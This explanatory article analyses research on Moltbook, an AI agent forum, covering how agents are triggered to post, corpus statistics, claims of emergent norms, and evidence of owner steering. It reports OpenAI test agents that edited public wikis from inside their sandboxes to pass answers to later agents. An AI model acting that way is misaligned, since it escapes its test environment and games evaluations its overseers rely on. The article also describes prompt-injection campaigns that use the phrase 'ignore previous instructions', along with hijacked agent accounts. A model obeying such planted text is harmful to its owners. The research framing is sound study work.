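# What statistics from AI agent forums can show about machine society and alignment

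## Agent forums and the records researchers make of them

An agent forum is a website where AI agents, which are programs built on language models, post, comment and vote, while people can at most watch. Moltbook, by far the best known, opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities (called submolts), reply to one another in threads and earn points (called karma) from other agents' votes. They have written millions of posts, all public, and research groups have been copying and counting them almost since the first day.

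Researchers can ask what the counts show about society and about alignment. The question about society is whether large numbers of AI agents, left to interact, develop anything like the groups, habits and norms of human communities. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and it comes up here because some of the posts that made Moltbook famous read like agents trying to escape human notice.

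Researchers and commentators interpret the record in three ways. The society reading is that it shows collective behaviour arising from interactions between agents. The steering reading is that people produce the notable content through agents they own and instruct. The autocomplete reading is that agents reproduce patterns from their training data with little regard to one another. Different readings could be true of different posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a study of the forum's first three and a half days, raised an early version of the question when it asked whether posting there is "meaningfully social" or "largely an as-if performance".

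In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that he had asked his own copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, to take part, and that its comments were much like all the others. This early check shows that agents can produce this kind of text without a human faking it. It doesn't show why they produce it, because an agent could have passed the test by following close instructions, responding to its peers or reproducing patterns from old science fiction.

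### How an agent comes to post

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act as well as reply to messages. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as able to run code, browse the internet, manage files and use outside services in pursuit of a larger goal. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. OpenClaw runs in the background on the owner's computer, takes orders through ordinary messaging apps, and exchanges text with an external language model such as Claude or GPT.

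*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw into three parts. The gateway manages connections and carries out the commands that the model generates. Skills are text files that describe how to do particular things. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent to work through a list of recurring tasks. Agents use Moltbook through a skill.

To send an agent to Moltbook, an owner picks a model and can write a persona file, SOUL.md, describing the agent's character and interests. Both choices affect everything the agent later writes. The owner then sends the agent a one-line message telling it to read Moltbook's skill.md and follow the instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted that file in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after the forum launched. The file contains commands for downloading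 the forum's other instruction files, registering an account, reading the site, writing posts and comments, and founding submolts. Once registered, the agent gives the owner a link, and the owner claims the account by posting on X.

The most important passage of skill.md has the agent add an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, the task list on the owner's machine. In launch week the entry read roughly as follows: if at least four hours have passed since the last Moltbook check, fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server, follow it, and note the time. The two files share a name, but the owner controls the local one and the forum's operator controls the remote one. In early February the operator cut the interval to 30 minutes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some owners who connect through an Anthropic account, and owners can change the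 interval.

From this point on, the agent can post without anyone's attention. When the timer fires, OpenClaw starts a turn of the model and gives it the task list. The agent then fetches heartbeat.md, a checklist that includes looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. The forum's operator shapes the text at this step, since the operator wrote the checklist and can rewrite it for every agent at once.

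Next the agent requests the feed, which brings in other agents' posts in the order set by the forum's ranking. The language model's context window, the text it can process at one time, now holds the checklist, the feed, the persona file and any notes from earlier visits. The model uses this text to generate a title, a body and the name of a submolt. Its training has the most effect at this step, where it shapes the tone, the subjects the model falls back on when the instructions leave room, and the limits on what the model will write.

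The gateway sends the result to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs use the site. From February 25, the poster also had to solve a maths puzzle, meant to keep humans out, before the post became visible. Other agents then come across the post when their own timers fire, and it becomes part of the material they write from.

The owner can still intervene in this routine by sending the agent a topic, a draft or the exact words to post. The result goes through the same API and looks the same on the page. Other agents can also try to steer the agent with posts that directly address whatever program is reading. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, searched for such prompt injections, which are text planted in the hope that a model will treat it as an instruction. They flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35% of their collection. Their method matches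 set phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it probably also catches agents quoting or warning about injections, and it misses subtler attempts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the operator's influence by recovering 41 old copies of the instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and comparing forum activity before and after six changes. They concluded that hard limits and checklist steps changed behaviour at once, while general encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a checklist step. Daily posts fell by 48%, for instance, after a complete redesign of heartbeat.md around March 1.

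Some of these effects are less clear than they look. On February 14 the operator banned cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, the largest submolt, and crypto posts there fell by 83%. But their share of the submolt's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts had also dropped sharply at about the same time. On February 8 the operator limited new agents to three posts and twenty comments in their first 24 hours, and the average newcomer's first-day actions dropped from 32.9 to 4.0. Yet those newcomers still averaged 3.57 posts, which is over the limit, and did almost nothing else, though the rule allowed twenty comments. Something besides the rule probably contributed, perhaps a change in the kind of agent joining. The general claim remains plausible, because agents do fetch these files and act on them, but there was no group of agents still on the old instructions to compare with.

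### Moltbook since January

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026, after directing an AI assistant to write the code. Two days later, the home page listed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, according to Willison. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that by the fifth day the site claimed 1.5 million agents and a little over 124,000 posts. That is one post for every twelve accounts, so most accounts had never posted.

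The forum's strange posts drew the public's attention. One agent founded a religion, "crustafarianism", and built a website for it. After a complaint that humans were taking screenshots of the forum, other agents proposed a language for agents only. Elon Musk spoke of the very early stages of the singularity. Willison, who clearly enjoyed the forum, called much of it "science fiction slop" but also found useful technical notes, including an agent's account of controlling its owner's Android phone remotely. Scepticism followed within days. Platformer reported that many of the X posts that had spread the forum's fame were fake, and security researchers found that outsiders could access its database.

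Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum on March 10, after the initial rush had ended, and said that the team would join its Superintelligence Labs. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed the forum until October 6 and found that the number of agents posting or commenting each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. At the end of the study period, agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new agents appeared each day.

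In June the site claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner, whereas De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 agents that had written anything by October. Any average over the whole period mixes a few crowded weeks with a long stretch in which far fewer agents were writing.

### The main corpora

In this field, a corpus is a stored collection of posts, comments and account data. Researchers build one by repeatedly requesting new data from the forum's API. The Observatory Archive's program requests the 50 latest posts every two minutes and updates agents' profiles every 15 minutes, and it never posts or votes. De Marzo and colleagues' crawler, which collects data for Moltbook-Crawl, also returns to each post to retrieve its comment tree.

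The research teams had different purposes and processed their data differently after collecting it. Jiang and colleagues, who named their corpus after their group, TrustAIRLab, wanted to know what agents talk about and how much of it is harmful. They had two people label 381 posts by topic and toxicity, checked that a GPT-5.2 model's labels matched about 92% of the time, and then used the model to label the rest. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what happens when later models train on such text, so they filtered out spam and masked personal information, including passwords and access keys that agents had posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues, at the University of Passau, wanted to test whether Moltbook works as a social network or only looks like one.

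Two of the five corpora have kept growing. The table's count for the Observatory Archive comes from *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of how language differs between submolts, because the study is more recent than the archive's own description.

| Corpus | Described by | Posts | Comments | Window (2026) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook-Crawl | De Marzo and colleagues | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | Jan 27 – Oct 6 | Collective behaviour, compared with human forums |
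| Observatory Archive | Gautam and colleagues; count from *Attraction, Not Adaptation* | 3,105,136 | 1,691,560 | Jan 27 – May 6 | Continuous passive monitoring; safety research |
| Passau corpus | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | Jan 27 – Mar 9 | Social function; effects of instruction files |
| Moltbook Files | Brach and colleagues | 232,000 | 2.2 million | Jan 27 – Feb 7 | Effects of training models on the posts |
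| TrustAIRLab | Jiang and colleagues | 44,411 | Counts only | Jan 27 – Jan 31 | Topic and toxicity labels |

A corpus can keep growing under the same name. Brach and colleagues listed Moltbook-Crawl at 760,000 posts, ending on February 9, and it is now more than five times that size. Two papers that cite it may therefore be based on data from quite different periods of the forum's history.

The Observatory Archive has about three-quarters as many posts as Moltbook-Crawl but less than a tenth as many comments. The difference in end dates explains only part of this gap, since the archive's comment coverage is partial. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, uses another crawl that runs to July 31 and contains 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments. That crawl has about as many posts as the archive but ten times as many comments, so the choice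 between them matters a great deal for any question about conversation. However, more comments do not always mean more conversation. De Marzo and colleagues found that about half of the comments they had stored were on 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, and they excluded those posts from their analysis.

### What the records contain and what they lack

The fields in the Observatory Archive are fairly typical. Each post record has the title, text, submolt, time, score and comment count, and the account that posted it. A comment record also has the identifier of the comment it answers, if any, which researchers use to rebuild threads. An account record has the name, self-description, karma, follower numbers, creation date, whether an owner has claimed the account, and the owner's X handle. The Passau corpus adds the forum's own flags for verification, spam and deletion.

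Votes appear only as totals, so a researcher cannot tell how each agent voted. Gautam and colleagues also withhold the list of who follows whom, because clusters in it might help identify people who run groups of agents.

A corpus lacks nearly everything that happened before the text reached the API. The persona file and the other configuration and memory files stay on the owner's private machine, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that none of them is accessible from Moltbook. The corpus also lacks the owner's messages to the agent and any private reasoning, the working text that many models generate before their final answer. It doesn't record which posts were in an agent's context window when it wrote. Two similar posts may mean that one agent had read the other's post, or that two copies of the same model had received the same checklist.

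Even the name of the model behind an agent is usually unknown. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched the agents' self-descriptions and found a model named in 1.5% of them. Claude made up 89% of those mentions, but the owners and agents who name their model are hardly a fair sample, and the names are unverified.

As a result, researchers disagree about basic facts. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions. De Marzo and colleagues write that agents draw on context accumulated from earlier interactions, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* describes memory files as optional, which would make the answer vary from owner to owner. The public record does not settle whether an agent can remember the last agent it talked to, which matters a good deal for interpreting the forum as a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*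 (2026) finds it similarly hard to tell from public traces alone how much of the agents' activity comes from their own decisions and how much from user prompts. It treats Moltbook as a valuable large-scale testbed for open-ended interaction that offers only limited evidence on whether agents act autonomously or have stable objectives of their own.

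## The case that agents are forming a society

The society reading is a claim about groups, and it does not require any agent to have feelings or friendships. De Marzo and colleagues, who make the most careful case for it, take their terms from complexity science, which studies how birds in a flock or traders in a market follow local rules and together produce patterns that nobody planned. Such patterns are called emergent, here in the weak sense that they arise from interaction within a group and nobody wrote them into any of its members.

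A traffic jam is emergent in this sense, since no driver sets out to make one. Weak emergence doesn't require consciousness, and someone with a complete record of the interactions could trace how the pattern came about. But it does require interaction, so if a thousand agents greet newcomers with the same phrase because the same model wrote every greeting, the phrase is not emergent, even if it looks like a custom.

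Researchers make claims of three different strengths about Moltbook. The weakest is that the forum has human-like statistics, such as curves resembling Reddit's for how many comments posts receive or how quickly interest fades. A stronger claim is that agents influence one another, so that an agent would have written something different if its neighbours had. The strongest is that agents have created lasting norms or institutions, meaning rules, roles or organisations that outlive the agents who started them and constrain later arrivals. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones, because the curves can look human even if agents ignore one another, and agents can influence each other for months without creating a lasting rule.

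### Human-like statistics

In the October 2026 version of their paper, De Marzo and colleagues applied measures from earlier research on Reddit and Twitter to Moltbook's first eight months, excluding posts flooded with spam.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platform |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent, comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 (Reddit) |
| Tail exponent, subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
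| Exponent for the fading of comment growth | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |
| Exponent for direct replies against discussion size | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Exponent for upvotes against discussion size | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |

A tail exponent describes how quickly very large cases become rare. If the share of posts with k comments falls as k^(−α), a smaller α means more giant discussions. Moltbook's exponent, fitted to posts with at least 100 comments, is 2.22. At that value, about one in 17 of those posts would reach 1,000 comments, compared with about one in six at 1.8, a typical Reddit value. Giant discussions are rarer on Moltbook, but both distributions are heavy-tailed, so extreme cases turn up far more often than a bell curve would allow.

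The launch phase follows a clean power law with an exponent near 2.0, but over the full eight months a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually drops faster than any power law, fits the data better. This particular resemblance to human forums therefore weakened as Moltbook aged.

Attention on Moltbook fades fast. By the end of its first day, a post has on average 98.3% of the comments it will have after three days, according to the appendix of the paper by De Marzo and colleagues. Their 1/t curve is weaker evidence. They calculated how much each post's comment total grew in each half hour, as a fraction of the total so far, and found that the average growth falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age. They conclude that a ten-hour-old post receives comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. That conclusion is too strong, because this measure would fall as 1/t even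 if comments arrived at a constant rate. If a post gained six comments an hour, the next half hour would add 50% to its total after one hour, but only 5% after ten. The fitted exponent of −1.23 is steeper than −1, so it does imply some slowing.

The shape of discussions is another reason for caution. On Reddit, threads that are deep for their size tend to be narrow, and researchers found nearly the same inverse relation on Moltbook. They traced it to a pattern specific to Moltbook, where the longest chain of replies in a discussion has a median length of three and hardly grows as comments accumulate, so large discussions grow wider instead.

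Upvotes on Moltbook differ most clearly from the human pattern. When a discussion on Reddit is ten times larger, its post tends to have about ten times as many upvotes, compared with about six times as many on Moltbook (an exponent of 0.79).

### A null model for the heavy tail

The heavy tail is evidence of a society only if a process much simpler than a society would not produce it. Researchers check this kind of inference with a null model, a simple process that leaves out the effect in question. A natural choice here is a process that Herbert Simon described in 1955. Events arrive one at a time. With probability p, an event is a new post. Otherwise it is a comment on an existing post, chosen with probability proportional to its size, which is one plus its number of comments.

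After t events, a post of size k receives the next event with probability (1 − p)k/t, so a post that appeared at event s grows, on average, to size (t/s)^(1 − p) by event t. The posts larger than k are therefore those that appeared before event t·k^(−1/(1 − p)), and their share of all posts falls as k^(−1/(1 − p)). The share of posts with size exactly k falls faster by one power of k, so the tail exponent is 1 + 1/(1 − p).

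Moltbook's 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments give p = 0.176 and hence an exponent of 2.21, close to the 2.22 that De Marzo and colleagues fitted. The process also implies that about 55% of posts never receive a comment, and the paper's counts put the actual share at about 56%. This calculation is the reference's own, not the paper's.

The near-perfect match is partly luck. The fitted exponent of 2.22 excludes the spam-flooded posts, but the totals behind p = 0.176 include those posts and their roughly 10 million comments. Without them, p is about 0.30 and the predicted exponent is about 2.43, which is still in the right region but no longer a match. Simon's process also ignores ageing, so a post from January would still collect comments in October in proportion to its size, whereas a real Moltbook post has nearly all its comments after a day. The process also cannot describe the forum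 accurately because a lognormal fits the full data better than any power law.

Simon's process still undercuts the inference, because it produces a tail about as heavy as Moltbook's without any reading, memory or regard for who wrote what. A ranked feed could produce the one rule the process needs. Moltbook's feed can rank posts by score, and score rises with discussion size, so agents that comment on whatever appears first would favour large discussions even if they had no interest in one another. The exponent would therefore look much the same whether the agents formed a society or only replied to the posts at the top of a list.

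### Copying as interaction

The best reply is that copying is itself social. People pick up words and habits largely because others around them already have them. Models that contain only copying and occasional invention reproduce the popularity curves of baby names and pop songs, even though choosing a name is a social act. On this view, Simon's process is a rough sketch of how a collective works, and its success supports the society reading. De Marzo and colleagues attribute Moltbook's regularities to agents following majorities and favouring content that is already popular.

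This reply works only if agents copy other agents, and Moltbook's records cannot show what an agent had in view when it wrote. Another episode left a better record. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions discovered that they could edit a few small public wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which the tests ran. They used the wikis to pass questions and answers to later agents. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reconstructs what each agent could see, which was possible because the wiki offered only the page an agent was editing and a list of recent edits.

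Researchers tracked how agents using 1,201 usernames chose where to write, what name to take and how to word a message. In each case, an agent's chance of picking an option was close to that option's share of what was visible. For example, a page that held a fifth of the last 100 edits received about a fifth of the newcomers' choices. The usernames contained 4,128 word-like pieces, such as "Scout" or "Helper", but only 256 different ones.

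In the paper's next model of page choice, each newcomer either creates a page, with probability 0.26, or picks one at random from the last 100 edits. Because old pages drop off the list, this model includes the ageing that Simon's process lacks. It still produces a heavy tail. In the model, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7% in the data.

Wording is better evidence of copying than page choice. OpenAI's system gave many agents the same task at about the same time, so they had reason to write on the same page even if they weren't copying anyone. Some agents labelled the fourth round of a test "R4" and others "#4", conventions that had arisen on the wiki itself. For coined terms like these, a newcomer's choice followed the proportions on the page almost one for one, with a slope of 0.94. Across all the conventions studied, when the page and the recent edits favoured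 opposite forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues caution that the logs show what was visible, not what an agent read. Even so, it is hard to see why the wording would match the page so closely if the agents were ignoring it.

A controlled experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) supports the same point. Two agents each needed information that only the other held, and they could pass it on only through a shared store. Agents running on the small model gpt-5-nano jointly succeeded in 15 of 49 trials with the store and in none without it. In a second, independent implementation, removing the store reduced successes from 8 of 50 trials to zero. However, agents running on claude-sonnet-5 succeeded at most once in 50 trials even with the store, so having a shared record does not guarantee that agents will use it.

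Together these studies make the general claim that agents affect one another quite credible. Applying it to Moltbook requires a further inference, because the agents there are in a different situation. The wiki agents came from one company's testing system and were all looking for answers to the same kinds of question, while Moltbook's agents run on many owners' machines, with different instructions and no common task.

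De Marzo and colleagues make two further arguments that concern Moltbook directly. First, they consider it implausible that people could have intervened in millions of individual interactions. That is reasonable, but an owner who writes a persona file once can influence thousands of posts without intervening again. Second, the fading of comment growth and the distribution of how long posts stay active look much the same in seven monthly samples from February to August, so neither pattern is peculiar to the launch period.

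The upvote result may be their strongest card. Agents that merely imitated Reddit should show upvotes growing in step with discussion size, and Simon's process has no votes in it at all. The authors tested four explanations for the exponent of 0.79, and none worked:

- Large discussions might attract more downvotes. But downvotes are only 0.31% of all votes, and subtracting them leaves the exponent unchanged.
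- Agents might vote for well-known authors regardless of the discussion. Yet the exponent stays below 1 among authors of low, middle and high standing, whether the authors measured standing by karma or by followers.
- Upvotes might stop arriving while comments continue. Both are almost complete after a day, and comparing posts at the same age gives an even lower exponent, about 0.67.
- Large discussions might be arguments, which draw replies but little approval. In fact the discussions with more agreement had the lower exponent, 0.754 against 0.809 for the rest.

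De Marzo and colleagues call the gap between approval and engagement a genuine signature of AI agents but leave its cause open. There are at least two possible mundane causes. First, an account can comment on a post many times but should be able to upvote it only once, so if larger discussions contain more repeat commenters, comments will grow faster than upvotes. The spam filter wouldn't prevent this, because it removes only discussions in which fewer than a fifth of the comments come from different authors. Second, the operator's checklist could be responsible, since it affected upvoting in the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues. In either case, the exponent would reflect the site's rules more than what agents approve of. Until someone tests these explanations, the upvote result shows a stable difference between Moltbook and Reddit but is not evidence of a collective preference.

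### Norms and institutions

The boldest claims about Moltbook came out within weeks of its launch, and the main studies behind them use no data from after February 20. These studies therefore describe the forum when it was most crowded and most publicised. The number of active agents later fell by more than 90%, which weakens any claim about lasting institutions.

Lin, Shih and colleagues (2026) proposed a "silicon sociology" in *Exploring Silicon-Based Societies*. On January 30 they downloaded the descriptions of 12,758 submolts, the forum's communities. They dropped 279 blank descriptions and another 8,317 whose text appeared more than three times on the site, which they attributed to scripts claiming names in bulk. They used an embedding model to convert each of the remaining 4,162 descriptions into 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together, and sorted them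 into eight clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. They then used Gemini 3 to suggest a theme for each cluster from word clouds, and refined the suggestions. They interpret the clusters on food, gaming and nationality as agents mimicking human life, and a cluster with phrases like "risk management" and "prediction markets" as an emerging "silicon economy".

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, so it would have found eight themes in almost any collection of text. More importantly, Lin and colleagues counted submolt descriptions and did not look at conversations. A submolt where nobody posted counts as much as a busy one, and a description that mentions markets is not evidence that anyone traded. They acknowledge that people may have written some of the descriptions, and that owners' files and the model providers' training shape the rest. The clusters show which subjects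 agents, or their owners, thought worth a community in the first three days.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from January 28 to February 5. It concluded that agents spontaneously develop governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. This conclusion was based on a search for keywords in ten categories. Governance had the most mentions with 99,952, followed by economy with 99,379 and cooperation with 81,219, while religion had 19,988. The paper also describes three phases: tribal bonding on days one and two, institution building on days three and four, and a "stable society" from day five.

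An agent that complains about a rule, speculates about AI politics or summarises the news could add to the count of governance mentions without any group having decided anything. The phases also have a simpler explanation. When nearly every account is new, many posts will be introductions, which probably explains much of the identity talk on the first two days. The share of introductions should fall as newcomers write fewer of the posts, whether or not anyone is building institutions. Five days is also a short period from which to conclude that a society is stable.

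The religion is a better example because it had identifiable content. Crustafarianism had five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine that compared changes in consciousness to moulting. Leaving aside who started it, its community had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, or about one in every 900 posts on the forum. That is enough for a shared joke or a small club. To count as an institution, it would need members who kept returning and who behaved differently because of the tenets, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure either.

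Zhang and colleagues also report much of the evidence against their own headline claim. Of the submolts, 47.3% went inactive within an hour of their creation. A single automated account, AmeliaBot, had reserved 30.1% of the submolts, and only a tenth of those ever received a post. Nearly nine in ten comments answered the original post directly, few links between agents ran both ways, and 51.2% of comments were exact copies of templates. Zhang and colleagues call this an "illusion of sociality", and their conference slides leave open whether the institutions reflect real coordination or patterns from training data. Their finding is best taken as one about what the agents wrote, which included a great deal of text about institutions in a few days.

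Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined whether agents enforce a norm by warning one another about risky instructions. They labelled 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) "action-inducing" because they contained at least one term from a list that included "run", "use", "should" and "how to". They classified 5,712 comments in a similar way, counting a comment as norm enforcement if it included wording like "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". They report that action-inducing posts drew a significantly higher proportion of such warnings, and they interpret this as a rudimentary form of social regulation without human oversight.

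The word list is so broad that "Agents should rest" would count as an action-inducing post, and a reply that called an idea "risky but brilliant" could count as enforcement. Manik and Wang show the difference in warnings in a chart but don't give its size or the result of a statistical test in the text, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Even a large effect would have another explanation, because developers train language models to warn people about unsafe commands, and a model would probably give the same warning in a private chat with one user. That caution would be a norm of the group, rather than a trait of the model, only if agents warned more, or differently, because of what other agents on the forum do. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether any agent carried out the instructions or heeded a warning.

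Zerhoudi and colleagues raise a similar objection to both early studies. They say that neither Lin and colleagues nor Manik and Wang checked whether the communities functioned as communities, or whether the behaviour came from the forum's instruction files.

If agents had developed working roles and habits of cooperation, they should be able to get something done together. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for this in 60,045 technical threads from the forum's first three weeks. They counted a thread as collaborative if it had at least three agents and five comments, included a technical keyword and lasted at least half an hour. Only 164 threads qualified, though the count probably missed some because the archive doesn't include every comment. Yee and Koh scored each of these threads from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for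 success, and 11 of them (6.7%) succeeded. The 6.7% figure is also quoted from *Molt Dynamics*, a paper by Yee and Sharma.

The 6.7% success rate depends heavily on how threads are scored. A thread earns 0.3 for containing code, 0.2 for including tests for it, 0.2 for valid Python syntax, and up to 0.3 for the length and emotional tone of its comments. A thread that solved a problem entirely in words could score no more than 0.3 and would count as a failure. The agents also had no assigned task, so 6.7% is closer to the share of group discussions that produced decent-looking code than to a rate of success at joint work.

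Yee and Koh also compared the collaborative threads with single-agent threads of similar length in the same submolts. The collaborative threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower, a large gap. They warn that several agents may have gathered around harder problems, which would make the comparison unfair. Even so, the result is no evidence that the agents had learned to work together.

The same paper reports that agents take on specialised roles and that ideas spread in cascades. Both claims need a null model as much as the heavy tail does. A single cluster of accounts that did very little contained 93.5% of agents, and the paper acknowledges that this cluster inflates its measure of how distinct the roles are. It counted a cascade whenever posts by two different agents shared a phrase of two to five words, which would happen thousands of times in ordinary English. The sizes of the cascades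 follow a power law, but so, roughly, do the frequencies of common phrases in any large body of text.

The sociologist Talcott Parsons set a much stricter standard, holding that every viable social system must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) divided these requirements into 64 functions, each marked present or absent, and searched public documents for evidence of them across the OpenClaw ecosystem, including Moltbook and the registry where agents' skills are published. At most 19% were present. In Parsons's model, institutions exchange money, power, influence and commitment through twelve channels, and none of these was working. Ruan concluded that the ecosystem is not yet a social system in the full sense.

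Many human forums would fail this checklist, and a critic of Parsons could reject it for assuming that societies tend towards integration. But Ruan looked for working arrangements, while Zhang and colleagues counted words. Ruan found a good deal of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance in the same ecosystem where agents had mentioned governance 99,952 times in nine days.

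## The case that owners are steering the agents

Agents on Moltbook wrote a great deal about religion and government without building much of either. One simple explanation is that people wanted such posts to exist, so owners told their agents what to write or wrote the notable posts themselves. Some had a motive, since a post in which a machine seemed to become conscious could make headlines, and a cryptocurrency called MOLT, which launched alongside the forum, rose by more than 1,800% within a day.

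Owners could be steering the agents without having written most of the posts, as long as they wrote the ones that mattered. The amount of steering could also vary widely, because an owner can control an agent closely or hardly at all.

### Degrees of steering

The most direct way for people to control what an account posts is to write the posts themselves, without an agent. Moltbook's API accepts text from any program that presents an account's key, a code that works like a password. In early February, the Wired journalist Reece Rogers posted on the forum by copying the commands that its instruction files give to agents. The news site 404 Media reported that a badly secured database let outsiders take over any agent.

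An owner can also prompt an agent for a single post by dictating the exact words, suggesting a topic or telling it to post something. In *Autoreflection* (2026), the philosopher Holly Lewis quotes an example of the last kind, in which an agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone. If that is accurate, the owner decided that the agent would post, and roughly when, but not what it would say.

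With a script, one person can run many accounts. The person chooses the accounts, the targets and the pace, and a language model or a set of templates supplies the words. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook, people got around the forum's checks on who was an agent and ran high-volume campaigns of spam and prompt injection. Users of human forums have long called accounts run this way sock puppets. The term applies even if the operator never reads the comments, because the campaign as a whole serves the operator's purpose.

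The loosest form of steering is a persona file that the owner writes once. *When Agents Talk* argues that these files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, and calls the result a "programmable persona", though it acknowledges that some owners direct their agents precisely while others leave them a lot of room. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reprints the standing rules for one agent, Sentinel, which is supposed to prefer commenting to starting threads, avoid strong opinions, keep its responses short and do nothing when in doubt. Under these rules, Sentinel should post less and write shorter comments than other agents, which would affect the statistics, but nobody could predict from the rules what it would write on a given day.

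A persona can still lead an agent to raise a subject that nobody prompted it to discuss that day. One of Lewis's examples is AI-Noon, the assistant of a Muslim household in Singapore, whose configuration included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. On January 29, it commented on another agent's post about error correction. It described *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet, as one of the earliest error-correction protocols. The term later appeared in thousands of posts and comments. AI-Noon's interest in hadith probably came from the household, but there is no sign that anyone asked it to make the comparison.

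An agent is a puppet when a person's choice determines what a particular post contains, or where or when it appears. Some persona files give owners this control and others don't, depending on the instructions in them. If an owner writes "mention this token in every post," the agent is as much a puppet in its hundredth post as in its first, however old the file is. An owner who writes "you are curious and fond of chess" influences the agent's posts without determining what any particular one contains.

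Another way to judge a post is to ask what caused it. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a follow-up to Scott Alexander's first post on the forum, sets aside whether agents are conscious and focuses on whether their posts have real causes. Suppose an agent complains that its owner has it working on an annoying cryptocurrency site. If the agent really has been working on such a site, the post reports something true about its work, even if a persona file gave it the grumbling tone. If the owner asked for a funny complaint, the post mainly reflects that request. Researchers usually can't tell the two cases apart from a corpus of posts, because it contains neither the agent's other work nor the owner's messages.

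Zerhoudi and colleagues report that owners and agents share only 1.9% of their topics, and conclude that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity. This counts against the idea that agents express their owners' interests, but it is weak evidence against steering in general. An owner who wants to sell a token or play a joke has no reason to pick a subject from their own profile.

### Li's study of posting times

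Most researchers have not tried to separate steered agents from unsteered ones. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of Moltbook data, says it cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or fully operated by one. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days, called authorship "fundamentally ambiguous".

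The central claim of *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is that people drove the viral stories about machine consciousness, religion and hostility to humans. Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's business school, released a first version on February 7 and a longer one on February 12. The longer version covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts, from Moltbook's launch to February 10.

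If a heartbeat timer wakes an agent every four hours, its posts should fall at fairly even intervals, but an owner who prompts it can do so at any moment and will break the rhythm. For each account with at least five posts, Li listed the intervals between posts, dropped those shorter than a second as probable duplicates, and divided the standard deviation of the rest by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is zero for perfectly even posting and rises as the intervals become more uneven. Li left comments out because an agent may comment whenever another account mentions it.

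Accounts that scored below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group and 29.9% in between. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify. The human-influenced group therefore makes up less than a tenth of all accounts.

A low score is good evidence that a timer triggered the posts, since few people would post by hand at even intervals for days. It does not show who chose the content. Li accepts that an agent may post promotional material at regular heartbeats on its owner's instructions. Persona files, the most common form of steering, do not affect this score. At best, the method can detect owners who intervene at irregular times, and even that assumes unsupervised agents post evenly.

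### Why unsupervised agents can post unevenly

Two worked examples, neither of them Li's, show how easily that assumption can fail. In the first, an agent has heartbeats at a fixed interval and posts with probability p at each one, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next has a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p². Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p). The interval cancels out, so the coefficient is the same whether heartbeats come every four hours or every 30 minutes.

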